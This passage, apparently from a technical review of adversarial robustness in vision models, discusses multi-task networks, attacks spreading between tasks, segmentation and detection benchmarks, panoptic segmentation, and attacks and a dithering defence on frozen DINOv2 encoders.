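| Edges, APGD | 81.8 | 135–172 | 79–378 |

Tuning the task weights seemed to protect segmentation and edge detection well against PGD, but the benefit disappeared under APGD. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking. They still recommend choosing auxiliary tasks carefully, because they report at least one helpful auxiliary task for every main task. That claim does not hold for edge detection under APGD, where every auxiliary task made the equally weighted network worse. For segmentation, the best auxiliary task gained only 0.01. For depth and surface normals, the best one cut the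 growth in error by a quarter to almost a half.

These networks did not use adversarial training, and none of this replaces it, since a surface-normal error that grows thirteenfold is still a failure. *GAT*, a follow-up by Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), adds auxiliary tasks to adversarial training to gain robustness without collecting more data.

### How attacks spread between tasks

Mao and colleagues suggested that if an attack makes a self-driving car fail at one task, the car can still rely on another. This depends on how much of the network the tasks share. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, compared networks whose tasks shared from none to all of the backbone's layers. They attacked one of three tasks on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, and measured the average damage to the other two as a fraction of the damage to the target. From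 no sharing to full sharing, this fraction rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation, from 0.17 to 0.53 for attacks on surface normals, and from 0.08 to 0.15 for attacks on depth.

An attack on one task's network can also degrade a separate network trained for another task. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a PGD attack at 16/255 on a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. The attacked images also cut the average precision of Mask R-CNN, which outlines individual objects and uses a ResNet-50 too, from 19.8 to 1.5. The average precision of a Mask2Former network with a transformer backbone fell less, from 21.0 to 9.4. The study proposes raising an alarm when a detector and a segmentation network disagree. This worked well when the attacker targeted one of the two, but an attacker who targeted both would be a harder test.

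Shared layers can also spread the benefits of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully shared NYUv2 network against attacks on one task or on all three. An attack on the plain sum of the losses mostly follows the segmentation gradient, so they also built a balanced attack that divides each task's gradient by that task's current loss. The table shows the average drop in performance across the three tasks, relative to the network's own clean scores, at a budget of 8/255. The drop can exceed 100% because an error can more than double.

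| Attack used in training (Zhang and colleagues) | Tested on segmentation attack | Tested on depth attack | Tested on balanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 105.7% | 88.5% |
| Segmentation only | 14.7% | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| Surface normals only | 20.2% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| Depth only | 16.6% | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Plain sum of all three | 13.2% | 13.2% | 16.6% |
| Balanced, all three | 13.6% | 12.8% | 16.6% |

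Training against attacks on a single task provided most of the protection, and training against attacks on all three added a little more. The balanced attack was no better for training than the plain sum. Similarly, MTD's separate handling of class and box losses gave object detectors no clear advantage. These percentages do not measure any loss of clean accuracy, because each network is compared with itself.

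### Benchmarks of 137 segmentation networks and detectors

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors. Almost none of the models had adversarial training. The study attacked the segmentation networks with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and the detectors with PGD and BIM, a closely related attack. It also tested both groups on 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, and the detectors on another ten that take the scene's depth into account. Each model's robustness score is its worst result across the attacks, and its generalisation score is its worst result across the kinds of damage.

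At an attack strength of 8/255, almost every segmentation network failed completely, so the team could not tell what made one more robust than another. Under ℓ2 attacks, which did less harm, networks with better clean scores also tended to be more robust. Among detectors, clean precision predicted performance on damaged images well but was much less useful for predicting robustness under attack. A few recent detectors did relatively well under attack, but only with large backbones.

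Transformer backbones were more robust to corrupted images in both detection and segmentation, though ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional backbone, came close to them in detection. Transformers were only slightly more robust to adversarial attacks. Model size mattered less than it does for image classifiers. For example, Mask2Former was more robust than InternImage, a segmentation network with many more parameters.

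The attacks ran for only 20 steps, and those used on detectors were not designed for detection. The team argues that such attacks are enough to rank models, even if they overstate robustness. But an architecture that makes gradients hard to follow could rank too high, as SECOND did among LiDAR detectors. This makes the rankings under attack less reliable than those under ordinary damage.

The benchmark provides little evidence about adversarial training because few adversarially trained models were available to include. For segmentation, its main analysis lists only two methods, DDC-AT and the robust-backbone training of Croce and colleagues, and DDC-AT is not robust. The team plans to add support for adversarial training to both benchmarks.

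### Panoptic segmentation

Panoptic segmentation combines two tasks. The network assigns a class to every pixel and also separates individual objects, so that two overlapping cars become two segments. For each class, panoptic quality (PQ) is the product of two scores:

PQ = segmentation quality × recognition quality

Segmentation quality is the average overlap between correctly matched segments, and recognition quality falls with every missed or falsely predicted segment. The reported figures are averages over the classes, so multiplying the two doesn't give exactly the reported panoptic quality.

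Li and colleagues applied their robust-backbone recipe for object detectors to PanopticFPN with a ResNet-50. Daza, Pont-Tuset and Arbeláez introduced the earlier robust version of this network in 2022. All scores below are for attacked COCO images.

| Network and attack (Li and colleagues) | PQ | Segmentation quality | Recognition quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Daza and colleagues' attack | 12.3 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
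| Ordinary, Li and colleagues' attack | 1.5 | 48.4 | 2.4 |
| Daza and colleagues' training, their own attack | 15.9 | 72.0 | 20.0 |
| Li and colleagues' training, their own attack | 20.6 | 72.6 | 26.1 |

The first two rows show that the earlier attack was much too weak. Li and colleagues could not run their own attack on the earlier robust network because its developers had not released the code or the weights, so their network's 4.7-point advantage probably understates the real difference. Almost all of that advantage comes from recognising more segments correctly, since the two trained networks outline matched segments about equally well.

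This preliminary test covered only one network and one attack, which targeted the classification loss with a perturbation limit of 4/255. But it suggests that a robust backbone helps with tasks other than detection, and the PIR-AT results indicate the same for semantic segmentation.

### One encoder for several tasks

Developers increasingly take a large pre-trained image encoder, freeze its weights and train only a small head for each task, so a weakness in the encoder affects every task. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, measured this on DINOv2, a widely used encoder, with 50-step attacks at just 3/255. They also tested a defence that reduces each colour channel to three levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels (dithering) and blurs the result. The last column uses the SIA attack, which is meant to survive such processing.

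| Frozen DINOv2 (Belousov and colleagues) | Clean | PGD, no defence | Clean, dithered | SIA, dithered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 94.9% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 79.6% |
| Segmentation mIoU | 79.3 | 10.5 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 6.41 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Image retrieval, average precision | 84.5 | 0.5 | 77.1 | 71.6 |

Segmentation kept a little of its score under PGD, while classification and retrieval lost almost all of theirs. Segmentation's larger number of outputs may not be the reason, because the attack raised plain cross-entropy and so wasted effort on pixels that were already wrong.

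*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that classification and segmentation heads on a frozen DINOv2 withstand flips, blurring and JPEG compression but not adversarial attacks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that targeting different parts of the encoder's attention layers harms different tasks.

Belousov and colleagues report that dithering also withstood an adaptive attack that rounds colours during its search but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Chen and colleagues found a similar approximation too crude for one kind of audio compression, so a better gradient estimate might also strengthen the attack on dithering.

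They turned to dithering because they consider adversarial training incompatible with frozen encoders. In a vision-language model, retraining the encoder can leave it mismatched with the language part. Robust CLIP, an adversarially fine-tuned version of the image-text encoder CLIP, carries this risk because its developers intended it for vision-language models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a 2026 comparison of vision-language models on classification, segmentation and visual question answering, found that Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. The tests used natural variation in images rather than perturbations within a budget, so they measure how much the training harms performance on other kinds of difficult image, not how well Robust CLIP resists the attacks it was designed for.
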